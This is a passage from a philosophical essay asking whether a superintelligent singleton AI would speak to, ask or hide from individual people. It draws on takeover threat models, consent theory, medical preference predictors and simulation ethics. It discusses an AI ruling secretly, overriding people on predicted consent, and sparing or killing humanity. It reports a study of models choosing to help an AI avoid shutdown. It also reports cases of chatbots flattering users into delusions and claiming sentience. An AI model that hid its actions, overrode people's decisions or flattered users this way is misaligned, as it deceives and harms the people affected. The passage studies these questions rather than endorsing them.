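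Yudkowsky answered that judges are easier to predict than one would expect from the complexity of their brains, because other people can imagine themselves in a judge's place. Nobody could do that with a mind much smarter than a human. If he is right, giving the AI a human manner could be dangerous, because the operator might expect it to behave like a kind uncle and be badly wrong about what it would do next.

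The objector accepted another reply, that people need to understand only the rules, not the process that produced them. An AI that understood people well could choose rules they would understand. That works if there are good rules simple enough for people to follow. Yudkowsky thinks modern law fails this test, and suggests that one person should be able to read all of it in a month while sleeping eight hours a night. At 250 words a minute for ten hours a day, that would allow about 4.5 million words, which is generous. But another commenter argued that law cannot be both precise and easy to understand. If the rules are short, people will disagree about what they cover. Unless the AI answers their questions, they will have to find out by experiment.

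Some people would also want the AI's company. An operator who works alone at night might enjoy talking to something that knew everything about turbines and remembered all her stories. The AI could give her a separate chatbot with no power over her, so that she could have a companion without having to please her ruler. She might still want to talk to the AI itself, for instance to ask why it had flooded her valley, if nobody else knew.

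One reader of the essay asked whether the people in Yudkowsky's improved world would know that the AI existed. The reader said they would lose all motivation to work if they learned that someone had made life easier, but they also wanted "fundamental choices, not choices within a scheme the FAI [friendly AI] dreams up". These wishes conflict, because keeping the AI secret might protect the reader's motivation but would also prevent people from rejecting its scheme.

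### Rule that nobody can see

A ruler is accountable if the people it rules can find out what it decided, ask for its reasons, and make it change its decisions or punish it for its mistakes. Nobody could force a singleton AI to do anything. But if people knew about it and it answered them, they could still ask for its reasons and point out errors, and an AI that cared about them would have a motive to listen.

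If the AI hid completely, they could not do even this. They would blame the rain when the valley flooded. They might spend years building a higher wall instead of asking the AI for new homes, because they would not know it had caused the flood to save a larger town downstream. The AI would also lose their criticism. It might know exactly how the flood affected the operator and still be wrong about which losses were worth imposing on her.

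Bostrom's note allows for a singleton whose inhabitants, or their elected representatives, decide its goals. This would make a singleton AI about as accountable as it could be, but the AI could not be completely secret, because voters have to know that it exists and roughly what it does. It could still be something people seldom notice, just as most people rarely think about their water company but can look up who runs it and complain when something is wrong with the water.

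Immanuel Kant argued that a policy affecting other people's rights is unjust if it can succeed only while it stays secret. This test helps to separate the two kinds of silence. An AI that kept out of sight because people preferred not to think about it could say so without undermining its policy. But if an AI pretended that it would not rescue anyone, people would stop believing the pretence once the AI announced it. That policy would fail Kant's test even if everyone was happier for it.

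Even an AI that left people alone would be the result of somebody's decision. In the comments under *What I Think, If Not Why*, Hanson objected that a programmer who gives an AI fair-minded values is still choosing its values. Many people would see trying to put such an AI in control of the world as an act of war against them. Yudkowsky replied that by this standard, choosing not to control people would be a way of controlling them, and that sharing out a pie fairly is not like seizing it. His reply is more convincing if the people who get the shares know who is dividing the pie. If the AI stayed hidden, people who would object to its rule would never find out about it.

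### A comparison with the hiddenness of God

Philosophers of religion have argued for decades about whether a powerful being that loved people would make itself known to them. The recent debate began with a 1993 book by J. L. Schellenberg, who argues that the existence of certain nonbelievers shows there is no God. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hiddenness of God* sets out the latest version of the argument, which runs roughly like this:

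1. If God exists, God loves every person perfectly.
2. Someone who loves a person perfectly is always open to a relationship with her.
3. She cannot take part in such a relationship unless she believes that the other party exists.
4. Some people could have a relationship with God and do not resist one, but do not believe that God exists.
5. Therefore God does not exist.

A loving God who is "open" to a relationship with a person would never do anything, or leave anything undone, that prevented her from having it just by trying, but would not have to seek her out. Schellenberg explains in *Divine Hiddenness* that a quiet inner experience of God's presence, suited to each person's needs, would be enough, so God would not have to write messages in the stars.

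By this standard, an AI that loved the operator could wait for her to speak first, as long as it let her know that it existed and answered when she called. This is an attractive compromise between silence and meddling, but Yudkowsky's worry about reliance still applies, because someone who can call on a superintelligence at any moment may stop solving her own problems.

A common reply to Schellenberg is that God's open presence would overwhelm people's freedom. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Divine Hiddenness Argument against God’s Existence* attributes versions of this reply to Richard Swinburne, Michael Murray and John Hick, who thought people need some "epistemic distance" from God to make real moral choices. Lovering (2004), in *Divine Hiddenness and Inculpable Ignorance*, examines Murray's version, which compares the believer to someone who hands his wallet to a mugger with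 a gun. Murray argues that if God's existence were obvious, the prospect of eternal punishment, or of missing an enormous reward, would leave at least some people with no reasonable choice except to obey, so they could take no credit for behaving well.

The operator could find herself in a similar position. If she knew that the AI watched everything she did and could cut off her water, she might be honest at work for that reason alone. But the threat would be what coerced her, and the AI could talk to her without threatening her. The AI would find it harder to stop her from hoping for favours. If it controlled every hospital, she might never feel free to be rude to it, even if it promised that her manners made no difference.

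Lovering answers that hiding can also prevent people from making moral choices. Through no fault of their own, some people conclude from God's apparent absence that nothing is right or wrong. Even if they are mistaken and often do good things, they never choose an action *because* it is good, so their good actions cannot develop their moral character. In the same way, the operator cannot act responsibly if she does not know what her actions do. If only the AI knows that opening a certain valve would flood a village, and it keeps quiet, she does not choose between right and wrong when she opens the valve.

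Schellenberg answers that people can develop within an open relationship. Teachers do not have to hide for their pupils to learn, since they can let them work on a problem without giving them the answer. Similarly, an AI could talk to the operator about her marriage for an hour without telling her what to do. This restraint would be harder for an AI with an excellent model of her, because it might foresee how each of its questions would influence her.

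Other critics doubt that perfect love has to seek a relationship. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a grandparent's love for distant descendants and a benevolent surgeon's love for a patient as comparisons. The surgeon wants the patient to recover and may never expect to hear from her again. An AI that cared in this way would talk to the operator only when talking would help her. An AI that valued the relationship for its own sake would have a reason to talk even when she needed nothing.

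The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes Travis Dumsday's suggestion that God might hide so that people do not neglect each other. It is easy to imagine people neglecting each other for an AI that is better company than their friends. Kirk Lougheed suggests that people can experience privacy and independence if God exists but hides. His argument is less persuasive for an AI. If it has a detailed person model of the operator and watches her constantly, its silence gives her only the feeling of privacy. Yudkowsky's distinction between steering one's life and believing that one does also applies here.

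Schellenberg can argue from God's silence to God's nonexistence because he defines God as perfectly loving. But a singleton AI is not loving by definition, so its silence would not show that it did not exist. Believers can reply to Schellenberg that God may hide for reasons people cannot grasp. The same reply would be a poor defence of a silent AI, because one that cared about people might look exactly like one that ignored them.

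### An AI that cares only slightly

This section has so far assumed that the AI cares about people a great deal. It might care only a very little, as most people do about wild birds. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares notes that horses survived the arrival of the car because some people like having them around. He agrees that an AI would not kill people if it liked having them around more than anything it could make from their atoms, but he doubts that anyone knows how to build such an AI.

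In a discussion with Soares that year, Paul Christiano argued that a little kindness might appear in an AI without anyone designing it. He said humans would together give far more than a millionth of their resources to respecting the wishes of weak creatures they encountered. Since humans are the only intelligent species anyone has observed, he thought it would be strange to be confident that an AI would give less than a trillionth. He added that an AI may also have many preferences, only one of which would need to be kind, and that companies train AI to imitate people and treat them well, whereas humans evolved without anyone trying to make them kind. Christiano still thought an AI takeover had about a 50% chance of killing billions of people.

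An AI that cared about people only slightly could still do a lot for them. The Earth receives less than half a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that gave up a billionth for people's sake could leave the whole planet in sunshine. A trillionth would not be enough for that, but it would still be nearly 500 times the 800 gigawatts that Yudkowsky estimates all human bodies run on, so the AI could keep everyone alive in some smaller habitat. His comparison with the billionaire who won't hand over $77 doesn't contradict this, because he applies it only to an AI that doesn't care about people at all.

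Yudkowsky argued against expecting an AI to be even slightly kind, because kindness in humans has many peculiar causes. For instance, humans evolved in small groups that had to trade favours, and they understand others by imagining themselves in their place. An AI would not share that history. Christiano replied that if so many ordinary circumstances each made humans a little kinder, kindness should be less surprising in other minds, which would have circumstances of their own. He took more seriously the argument that evolution shaped people's feelings while they were still fairly stupid, whereas companies go on training an AI as it becomes clever, which could remove its kindness if kindness made it perform worse.

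Soares instead objected that satisfying the wishes of the weak can mean almost anything. He asked whether a baby whose preferences were satisfied would get to grow up. He thought that people who met a young alien species would be more likely to teach it the meaning of friendship than to grant its wishes. An AI might likewise keep people alive but change them into something it liked better. By the end of the discussion, he had somewhat raised his estimate of how likely this outcome was relative to everyone dying.

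Soares and Yudkowsky argue in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* (2025), from the online supplement to their book, that an AI's many preferences would distort each other. People who want to preserve nature might still get rid of the mosquitoes that kill children, and an AI that wanted to preserve people might make similar changes to them. Soares and Yudkowsky describe several ways slight care could go wrong, though they expect the reality to be stranger. The AI would talk to people much more in some of these futures than in others.

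| What the AI does because it cares a little | How much it has to communicate |
|---|---|
| Grants any wish within a small budget of energy and matter, including a wish for humanity's destruction | It has to hear the wishes |
| Builds a small world that satisfies people's apparent preferences, including spite | It can simply watch what they do |
| Governs people by the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years | It has to make its rules known |
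| Pushes human development in a direction that suits its own tastes | It might talk to people constantly |
| Copies everyone's brain into a computer and leaves them alone, until one of them becomes a permanent dictator | None |

An AI could therefore spare people without ever speaking to them, and if it did talk to them, it might be changing them to suit itself. Whether it would talk to them depends on which facts about people it cares about, not on the energy required. Using 100 watts of computing power to talk to each person would take another 800 gigawatts in total, about as much as their bodies use. An AI that only wants the human species to continue has no reason to say anything once people are safe, but one that wants people to get what they want does have a reason, because many of them want explanations or someone to talk to.

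Christiano's reply to Soares depends on a different kind of communication, in which people tell the AI what they want. He thought that if an ordinary kind person tried to help some creatures and saw that they hated the help, the person would stop and try something else. He was imagining creatures that could say clearly what they wanted, as people can. An AI with this sort of kindness would have to notice when the operator objected to what it was doing and take her objection seriously, but it could do that without ever replying to her.

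## If it could predict your answer, would it still have reason to ask you?

An AI that wanted to respect the operator's wishes might know them before she said anything. Suppose it wants to flood her valley to save a larger town, but only if she would agree to move. Its person model of her predicts that she would, so it has its robots move her furniture to a new house while she is at work. When she finds out, she admits she would have said yes but is furious anyway, though it is hard to say what she has lost if the prediction was right.

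People usually ask a question because they want to know the answer. The better the AI's model of a person, the less it learns from her answer, and if the model were perfect, it would learn nothing. The AI would then need some other reason to ask.

### Acting on what people would want

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that a superintelligence should at first act on what people would want if they understood more, which may differ from what they say they want. In his opening example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would not help him, because he wants the diamond. Yudkowsky calls this underlying wish Fred's "volition". A helper who knew where the diamond was could tell Fred, let him look inside both boxes, or quietly move the diamond into box A. Fred could get the diamond in all three cases,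 but in the last he would never learn of his mistake.

Humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition" is roughly what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they want to be, and had grown up further together. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is to protect others. An AI looks into Fred's mind and finds that his real motive is hatred. Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his. If he had outgrown it, the plan would horrify him, so the AI does not count the killing as part of his volition.

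The AI would act where the wishes it had worked out for different people agreed. It would weigh the strength and clarity of those wishes as well as the number of people who held them, so a strong, settled preference among 10% of people might cancel a weak, confused one among 60%. Yudkowsky uses "spread" for the AI's uncertainty about what a person would want, "muddle" for contradictions in what she would want, and "distance" for how hard it would be to explain the result to her as she is now. She would readily agree with a nearby result once she heard the explanation, but would find a very distant one incomprehensible. He thought that distant wishes should have much more power to stop the AI from doing something than to make it act.

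The scheme involves very little conversation, because the AI would learn what people want from models of their minds. Early on, if people's wishes turned out to be too chaotic, the AI should call a programmer or shut down rather than guess. Yudkowsky also considered appointing a "Last Judge", a broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no, though he was not sure this would be necessary. After that, the AI would leave options open where humanity had not yet made up its mind. People could also influence the AI by voting directly, without it having to speak to them, and their votes would count for more as their decisions came closer to what they would want on reflection.

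Yudkowsky wanted an AI that would "shut up and help". He guessed that an AI that argued with people, or even showed them its reasoning, would do harm, because they would start to consult their extrapolated volitions instead of working out their own philosophies.

Yudkowsky set a stricter rule for human helpers. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a friend should accept his decision, because people are bad at judging each other's volitions and too inclined to meddle. Yudkowsky thought an AI needed different precautions. If a genie warned Fred that his wish would kill him, then granted it because he insisted, Yudkowsky would see little moral difference between that and shooting him. But an AI that overrules Fred has to be right about him, and Fred cannot check its reasoning if it never explains itself.

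If the AI only set a few background rules, as Yudkowsky hoped, it would rarely need the operator's permission, though it would need permission to flood her valley.

### Is a predicted yes a yes?

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave the best-known argument against treating predicted consent as consent. John Rawls had defended his principles of justice by arguing that people would agree to them if they did not know their own talents and tastes. Dworkin replied in *The Original Position* (1973) that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all", rather than a weaker kind of contract.

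Dworkin imagines two people playing poker who find in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short. One wants to throw in the hand, but the other refuses because he is about to win. The first might say, "You would have agreed to this if I had raised it before we started." Dworkin thinks the first player's point is that the proposal is obviously fair. If it is, its fairness is the reason to accept it, and the imaginary agreement adds nothing. And if the second player would have agreed beforehand only because he was desperate for a game, that gives him no reason to give up the hand now.

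In another example, Dworkin owns a painting that he would have sold for $100 on Monday. On Tuesday, he discovers that it is valuable. No court should make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because he would have accepted that price on Monday.

These examples count against relying on some of the predictions an AI might make. The operator might have agreed to leave the valley last year, before her daughter moved in next door, or she might agree today only because she is afraid of the AI, but neither fact would entitle it to take her house.

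But Dworkin makes an exception for a doctor who finds a man unconscious and bleeding. If the doctor has every reason to think the man would consent to a transfusion, this helps to justify giving him one, even if he later condemns it after a religious conversion. Dworkin says the man has lost nothing by not being consulted, because he would have agreed then, in those circumstances. With a perfect person model, the AI could know the same about the operator. Dworkin's argument therefore doesn't show what is wrong with acting on an accurate, up-to-date prediction, unless it matters that she was awake and the AI could have asked her.

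Stephen Darwall's *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006) gives a reason why asking might matter. If someone is standing on your foot, you or a bystander can point out that you are in pain and that less pain would be better. You can also *demand* that the person move, because it is your foot and you have the authority to demand it. Darwall argues that reasons of this second kind depend on people being able to address claims to each other and hold each other to account.

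Consent seems to work similarly. If the operator agrees to move, she releases the AI from a duty not to destroy her home. Correctly predicting that she would agree does not release it, just as a debtor still owes money after correctly predicting that his creditor would forgive the debt. On this view, the AI could correctly predict her decision and still wrong her by acting before she made it.

People who judge actions only by their outcomes would reply that the harm was her anger, which the AI should have predicted and counted as a reason to ask. They see no harm if she would never have found out or would not have minded. Few people would insist that an AI talk to them before replacing a leaking pipe under their house while they were out, though most would want it to do so before arranging their marriage.

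The two sides can agree on a practical solution, in which the AI asks her once what kinds of decisions it may make without her. She can allow it to repair pipes but not to move her furniture. The two sides still disagree about decisions that this permission does not cover, and better predictions will not settle the dispute.

If the AI's predictions are sometimes wrong, the outcome view also supports asking people. An AI that predicted correctly for 99% of the eight billion people alive would still be wrong about 80 million of them. For something as important as a home, correcting those errors would be worth a short conversation with each person. The AI could skip the conversation when it was nearly certain and little depended on the answer.

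There may also be no single answer to predict. The operator might agree to move if the AI first told her about the children in the larger town, but refuse if it first showed her a picture of her garden under water. Both approaches could be honest. If the AI relies on its model of her, it has to choose which conversation to simulate, and so it partly chooses her answer. In a real conversation it would still choose how to begin, but she could ask questions, talk to her neighbours and take a week to think about it.

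### Patients who cannot answer

Medicine has a practical version of this problem. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes a 26-year-old woman, S, whose heart stops and who suffers severe brain damage. Six months later, she is in a persistent vegetative state. Her doctors must decide whether to keep feeding her through a tube, but she left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted.

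In many countries, the person who decides for a patient who cannot decide for herself must follow a standard called substituted judgement. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) divides this standard into a factual question about what the patient would have decided if she had been able to, and a moral claim that the answer should determine her treatment.

Relatives often get the factual question wrong. According to Earp and colleagues, they do only slightly better than chance when it is medically unclear which treatment is best. A 2006 review by David Shalowitz and colleagues found that relatives were right about 68% of the time. The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler therefore proposed a "patient preference predictor" in 2014. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) explains that the predictor would use large surveys asking people about their background, values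 and the treatment they would want in various situations. A statistical model would then estimate what a patient with similar characteristics would choose. For S, it might find that most young women like her would refuse the feeding tube.

Critics objected that this reflects other women's preferences more than S's. In response, Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version, a kind of digital twin, which would be a language model trained on a patient's own emails, medical records and other writing, ideally with her permission. It might predict that S, unlike most women of her age, would want the doctors to continue.

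Starke and colleagues published the first test of a predictor built with machine learning. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), a summary from the Institute of the History and Ethics in Medicine in Munich, reports that they used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. They trained three models to predict whether someone would want doctors to attempt resuscitation if their heart stopped. One used only demographic data, another used information likely to be in medical records, and the third added personal preferences. All three predicted people's answers better than those people's partners did, and the best model was 70.6% accurate.

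This is only slightly above the 68% in the 2006 review, and it concerns a single yes-or-no question. The third model also used survey answers, not a lifetime of emails. Earp and his co-authors had not yet completed their own prototype in April 2026, according to *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026). They are encouraged by the digital twins that Park and colleagues built, though much of those twins' accuracy came from answers that most people share.

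Nobody can check a prediction about S by asking her. If she recovered, her illness might have changed her views. So researchers have to test predictors on people who can still answer, by asking them about imaginary situations. Patients also change their minds. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their treatment preferences unpredictably.

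Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that a personalised predictor faces a dilemma. If S once wrote to a friend that she would never want a feeding tube, her family can read the message and see when she wrote it and whether she was joking, details a model might lose in training. If she wrote nothing relevant, the model will fall back on what is typical of other people while still sounding like her. Marchegiani suggests using AI to find and display the patient's own statements. The dilemma may not cover every case, because many small clues could together show something about S that no single message does. But her family would have trouble telling such an inference from a guess.

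Another objection is that a machine cannot appreciate a patient's reasons. Earp and colleagues reply that doctors already accept a relative's word about what a patient wanted, even if the relative never understood why.

Jakob Thrane Mainz raises a different problem, the "objection from higher-order preferences," which is that patients may care how others decide for them as well as what they decide. For example, a patient might not want anyone to infer her wishes from her social media posts, or might want her family to decide even if they would decide badly. Earp and colleagues would let people refuse the predictor in advance. They also cite a study in which only 21.8% of patients still put their family's involvement first after learning that relatives often don't know what patients want.

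Annoni (2024), in *Should artificial intelligence guide surrogate decisions in healthcare?*, doubts that any prediction can respect the autonomy of someone who can no longer decide, since autonomy involves more than receiving the right treatment. He thinks predictors could still be worthwhile because they honour the patient's identity and relieve her family. Benzinger and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, connect such disagreements to two ideas of autonomy. A good prediction can support autonomy if autonomy means that decisions fit one's preferences, but no prediction can if it means making one's own decisions.

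### When the patient is awake

If S could speak, her doctors would ask her. A predictor that is right 70% of the time may be useful when the alternative is a relative who is right 68% of the time, but her own answer is usually better evidence of what she wants. It also gives or refuses permission.

The difference is clearest when a patient's choice conflicts with her values. Suppose she wants to live but is so afraid of needles that she would refuse a drip that could save her. Earp and colleagues said in 2026 that a predictor should follow her deeper values, so doctors could give her the drip while she was unconscious. If she is awake and competent, they can try to calm or persuade her, but in most countries they have to accept her refusal. Yudkowsky's scheme could overrule her in both cases. Predicting the choices of patients who cannot answer therefore does little to justify an AI that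 does the same for people who can.

Predictions can still help someone who is awake. Earp and colleagues mention a suggestion that a predictor could fill in a form about future treatment for the person to correct and approve. The AI could likewise draft the operator's answer about the valley and show her what the draft was based on. But she might approve it because it sounded confident or because correcting it was a nuisance, so for important decisions it might be better for the AI to ask her before showing her a draft.

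### The model might be someone

An AI could try to avoid mistakes without asking by making its model of the operator more and more detailed. At some level of detail, the model might itself be a person. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses "mind crime" for wrongs that an AI commits against minds inside its own computations. He imagines an AI that creates trillions of conscious simulations to learn about human psychology, exposes them to various situations, and destroys them when they are no longer useful, as scientists do with laboratory rats.

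*Nonperson Predicates* (Yudkowsky, 2008) explains how this could happen by accident. Astronomers came to predict the planets very accurately by simulating simplified versions of them moment by moment. An AI trying to predict people as accurately might end up simulating them too. An accurate model of Yudkowsky would say that it was Yudkowsky and that it was conscious, for much the same reasons that he does. The AI might test an enormous number of such models and delete each one that made a wrong prediction.

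Iain M. Banks calls this difficulty the "Simming Problem" in his novel *The Hydrogen Sonata* (2012), where machines face it when they try to predict how a society will react to their actions.

If an AI tested 20 questions for each of the eight billion people alive, and tried each question on 1,000 new versions of that person, it would create and delete 160 trillion copies. It could let the copies live on instead, but then it would have to give each one a decent life.

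This gives an AI that cares about such copies a strong reason to ask the real operator, who can answer and then carry on with life. If the AI asked a conscious copy instead, it would still be talking to someone, but that would be a different person, who never agreed to take part and may die when the conversation ends.

Yudkowsky's own remedy is for the AI to test each model before running it. *Nonperson predicate*, a short LessWrong entry, gives the test two possible answers, "Don't know" and "Definitely not a person". The test may return "Don't know" even for a pocket calculator, but it must never return "Definitely not a person" for a model that is a person. In 2008 Yudkowsky had no useful version of this test. One commenter asked why the programmers could not leave the problem to the AI. The reply was that the AI would have to understand consciousness without simulating anything conscious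 in the process.

### Would a coarse model do?

The argument is much weaker if the AI can predict people without simulating them in such detail. Banks's machines can solve most of their problems with cruder methods, and Yudkowsky remarked in 2004 that he could roughly imagine other people without creating anyone in his head. The simplest Swiss model, which hardly anyone would think was conscious, used only demographic data and still predicted people's wishes about resuscitation better than their partners did.

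It is harder to be sure whether models between that one and an emulation are conscious. Yudkowsky argues that nobody knows whether leaving out most of a person's details makes a model too abstract to be anyone, since the simplified parts still interact and the whole might be conscious. A digital twin's claim to be conscious would not settle the matter, because a language model can learn to say this by imitating people.

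A coarse model of the operator avoids most of the moral risk but makes more mistakes, while a very detailed one may be more accurate but carry more of that risk. The mistakes and the moral risk are both reasons to ask her instead. A model of intermediate detail might predict her choices almost perfectly without being a person itself, and nobody has shown that this is impossible. If an AI had such a model, the remaining reasons to ask would be that she wanted it to or that the decision was hers to make.

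Coarse models are also better at predicting groups than individuals. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI that avoided conscious simulations might still be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of humanity would agree to some proposal. That could be enough to choose rules for everyone. But if 1,000 people lived in the operator's valley and agreed at the same rate, the AI would expect about 200 to refuse to move but might not know which ones. Benzinger and colleagues warn that predictions are least reliable for patients whose wishes are unusual for their age or sex, or who are poorly represented in the data, as some migrants are. An AI with a coarse model would learn the most by asking people like them.

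## Why would it speak to one person rather than another?

A human ruler has to choose whom to see. At ten minutes per person and sixteen hours a day, meeting all eight billion people would take about 228,000 years. So someone who gets an audience can assume she has something the ruler wants, or that somebody recommended her. An AI does not have this limit, since it can run as many copies of itself as it has computers for. According to Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026), OpenAI says 800 million people use ChatGPT every week.

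A singleton AI would need almost no extra resources to hold one more conversation. If it had a reason to talk to the power station operator that applied equally to her neighbours, it would talk to them too. If it talked only to her, either she differed from them in a way that mattered to it, or it had a reason to have few conversations.

### Who would hear from it

An AI that needs something will contact the people who can supply it. Before it dominates, while it still depends on human work and permission, these could include ministers, technicians and its operator. Later, few people would have anything to offer. Rare knowledge, such as an old engineer's memory of where his company buried its waste, might stay useful longest, but the AI would need to ask him only once. It would choose people for what they could supply rather than for who they are, so if the operator changed jobs, it would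 talk to her replacement.

It might also want to know what people in general think. If it asked a random sample of 1,000 people a yes-or-no question, the share who said yes would usually be within about three percentage points of the share among everyone. Each person would have only a one in eight million chance of being picked, but the people it spoke to would be wrong to think they were special, because it would have chosen them at random.

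If the AI answers people who ask for help, they select themselves. Even if it spoke only to people in serious danger, it would speak to many people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which is 1.2 million people a week out of 800 million users.

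An AI that cared equally about everyone would offer to talk to everyone, or to no one if it thought silence was better for them. It could say different things to different people, just as a fair doctor spends more time with sicker patients. But it could not secretly advise the operator on selling her house without also advising the buyer, because that would help her at his expense.

Secrecy is the only reason for the AI to limit the number of its conversations, since each person it confides in might expose it. But secrecy gives it no reason to talk to anyone. A secretive AI would speak only to people it needed, and it would rarely have to tell them what it was.

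| Why it speaks | Whom it contacts | What they would probably hear |
|---|---|---|
| It wants something | Whoever can supply it | A specific request or offer |
| Someone needs or asks for help | Whoever needs or asks | Help with the problem |
| It cares equally about everyone | Everyone or no one | An offer that others get too |
| It wants something but has to stay hidden | As few people as possible | As little as possible, perhaps under a false name |

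An AI could also have favourites, as people do. The definition of a singleton AI doesn't rule this out, and some writers hope to become favourites themselves.

### Writing for a future AI

Language models learn from text on the internet, so anything a person publishes there may affect later models. In *You Should Write More Online*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that people who stop publishing out of fear are erasing their values and preferences from the future. He suspects that text written now could matter a great deal, because later models may learn largely from text generated by earlier ones. He also reports that current models have a "Gwern" persona, a mentor who tends to appear when a conversation turns to language models.

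The economist Tyler Cowen, in *Consider your words carefully, AI is listening*, gives three reasons to write for AI. A writer can teach it things that it will pass on to human readers, persuade it that the writer is important, and leave enough writing for great-grandchildren to consult a model of the writer. The second reason is the closest to hoping to be singled out. Scholars tend to cite people who cite them, and Cowen thinks AIs may have learned similar norms of reciprocity, so he recommends being nice to them. He admits this is conjecture.

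In *Writing For The AIs*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander has doubts about all three aims. ChatGPT sometimes refers him to his own posts, and he thinks this is useful, but he expects AI to write equally good summaries within a few years. He thinks companies' later training will affect an AI's beliefs more than anything he writes. Even if it didn't, his essay on religion would barely affect an AI that simply averaged everything it had read on the subject, and an AI that thought the question through for itself would go far beyond his essay. One writer can therefore have influence only if the AI falls somewhere between these cases. The blogger Sean Goedecke wants his ideas in the training data so that models will share them with human readers, but he agrees that trying to shape an AI's personality this way is pointless.

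A reader of Astral Codex Ten replied that a superintelligence has to start out less than human and learn from people as it develops, so a writer could matter at that stage. But the writer's early influence would have to last. *Baby Shoggoth Is Listening*, in The American Scholar, explains that each new round of training might amplify an idea, or AIs might rely less on human text as they improve.

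Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested how much training on text about AI affects a model's behaviour. They trained several language models from scratch and asked each to choose between an acceptable action and a harmful one, such as helping an AI avoid being shut down. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the harmful action 45% of the time. Removing most text about AI lowered the figure to 31%, while keeping that text and adding documents about AIs behaving well lowered it to 9%. After the same later training and an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the first model still chose the harmful action 34% of the time and the last 9%.

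What people write about AI can therefore affect how it behaves, but the added documents made up about 1% of the training text, or some 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Someone who published ten million words in a lifetime would supply about 13 million tokens, less than 0.3% of the added text. A company that wanted a different result could generate far more text than any writer.

One person can more easily contribute facts that nobody else has recorded. In *Writing for LLMs So They Listen*, Gwern imagines a farmer writing, in an African language that barely appears online, about how he built a fence, what broke and which proverb the neighbours quoted when they came to help. Gwern advises against fiction, because models learn to keep it separate from everything else. They can describe the Floo Network from the Harry Potter books, but they don't recommend it as a way to get to work.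 He also advises against trying to influence a model with fake documents from the future, since it can usually detect them.

A writer who becomes known to an AI may still not hear from it. The more she publishes about herself, the better the AI can model her, and the less it would learn by asking her anything. Writing makes sense if she wants the AI to take her views into account, but it could slightly reduce her chance of a conversation.

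Some people write directly to a future AI. Chakrabarti's (2025) open letter *Epistle to the Successor* revises a 2023 appeal by James Miller, Olle Häggström and others that asks a superintelligence to spare humanity. Chakrabarti assumes that the AI neither loves nor hates people, and so appeals mostly to its own interests. Chakrabarti argues that the AI might be in a simulation that tests how it treats weaker beings, or might one day meet aliens who will judge it by its record. It might also want to establish a norm against destroying one's creators before it creates powerful agents of its own.

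Chakrabarti concedes that a superintelligence probably knows these arguments already and may be able to refute them. The letter might still be evidence of what people want. Chakrabarti writes that people who expected an AI to kill them would value a chance to argue first, even if they failed to change its mind, and therefore asks an AI that believes it shares humanity's values to hold long discussions with a reasonably representative group of people before it replaces them. The request would matter only to an AI that cared what people wanted, and a representative group would probably not include the people who wrote the letter.

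### People who believe an AI has chosen them

Since 2025, journalists and doctors have described chatbot users who came to believe that an AI had given them a special role. Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, asked ChatGPT a question about pi in May 2025. It soon told him that he was creating a new framework for understanding the world. When he objected that he had not finished high school, it answered that this was probably why it was good that "someone like you" was doing it. He came to believe that his mathematics could break encryption and had made ChatGPT sentient, and he warned the American and Canadian authorities. Michigan Public also describes James, a man in New York State who thought he was talking to a "digital god". He spent $900 on a computer to free it from OpenAI, and kept the mission secret in case the company shut it down.

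Longreads (2025) quotes a New York Times report in which ChatGPT told a Mr Torres that the world was built to contain him but had failed, and that he was waking up. According to Tom's Hardware, the same report describes how the chatbot cast a man as a "Chosen One" like Neo, the hero of *The Matrix*. Brooks and Torres had no history of such illness.

In doctors' published cases, it is often hard to tell how much the chatbot contributed. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who believed that coded messages in online media were guiding him on a "mission". He already believed this when he was referred for treatment, and only later began to spend most evenings with a chatbot. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose chatbot had suggested that she had supernatural powers, but she also had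 a fever and had not slept for a week. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man whose chatbot appeared to confirm his delusions, and it contradicted medical advice, but his mania was caused by drugs.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people, most of whom reported that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages, and claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2%. These figures are approximate, because a language model classified the messages and agreed with human judges about 78% of the time. Conversations tended to go on longer after messages of either kind. These messages may have kept people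 talking, or chatbots may have sent them more often when people were already absorbed.

Chatbots may flatter people in this way because people like it. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. In some, Claude validated users' claims to a grand spiritual identity with words such as "CONFIRMED". Users gave the potentially distorting conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that trains its models on user approval may encourage such replies without meaning to.

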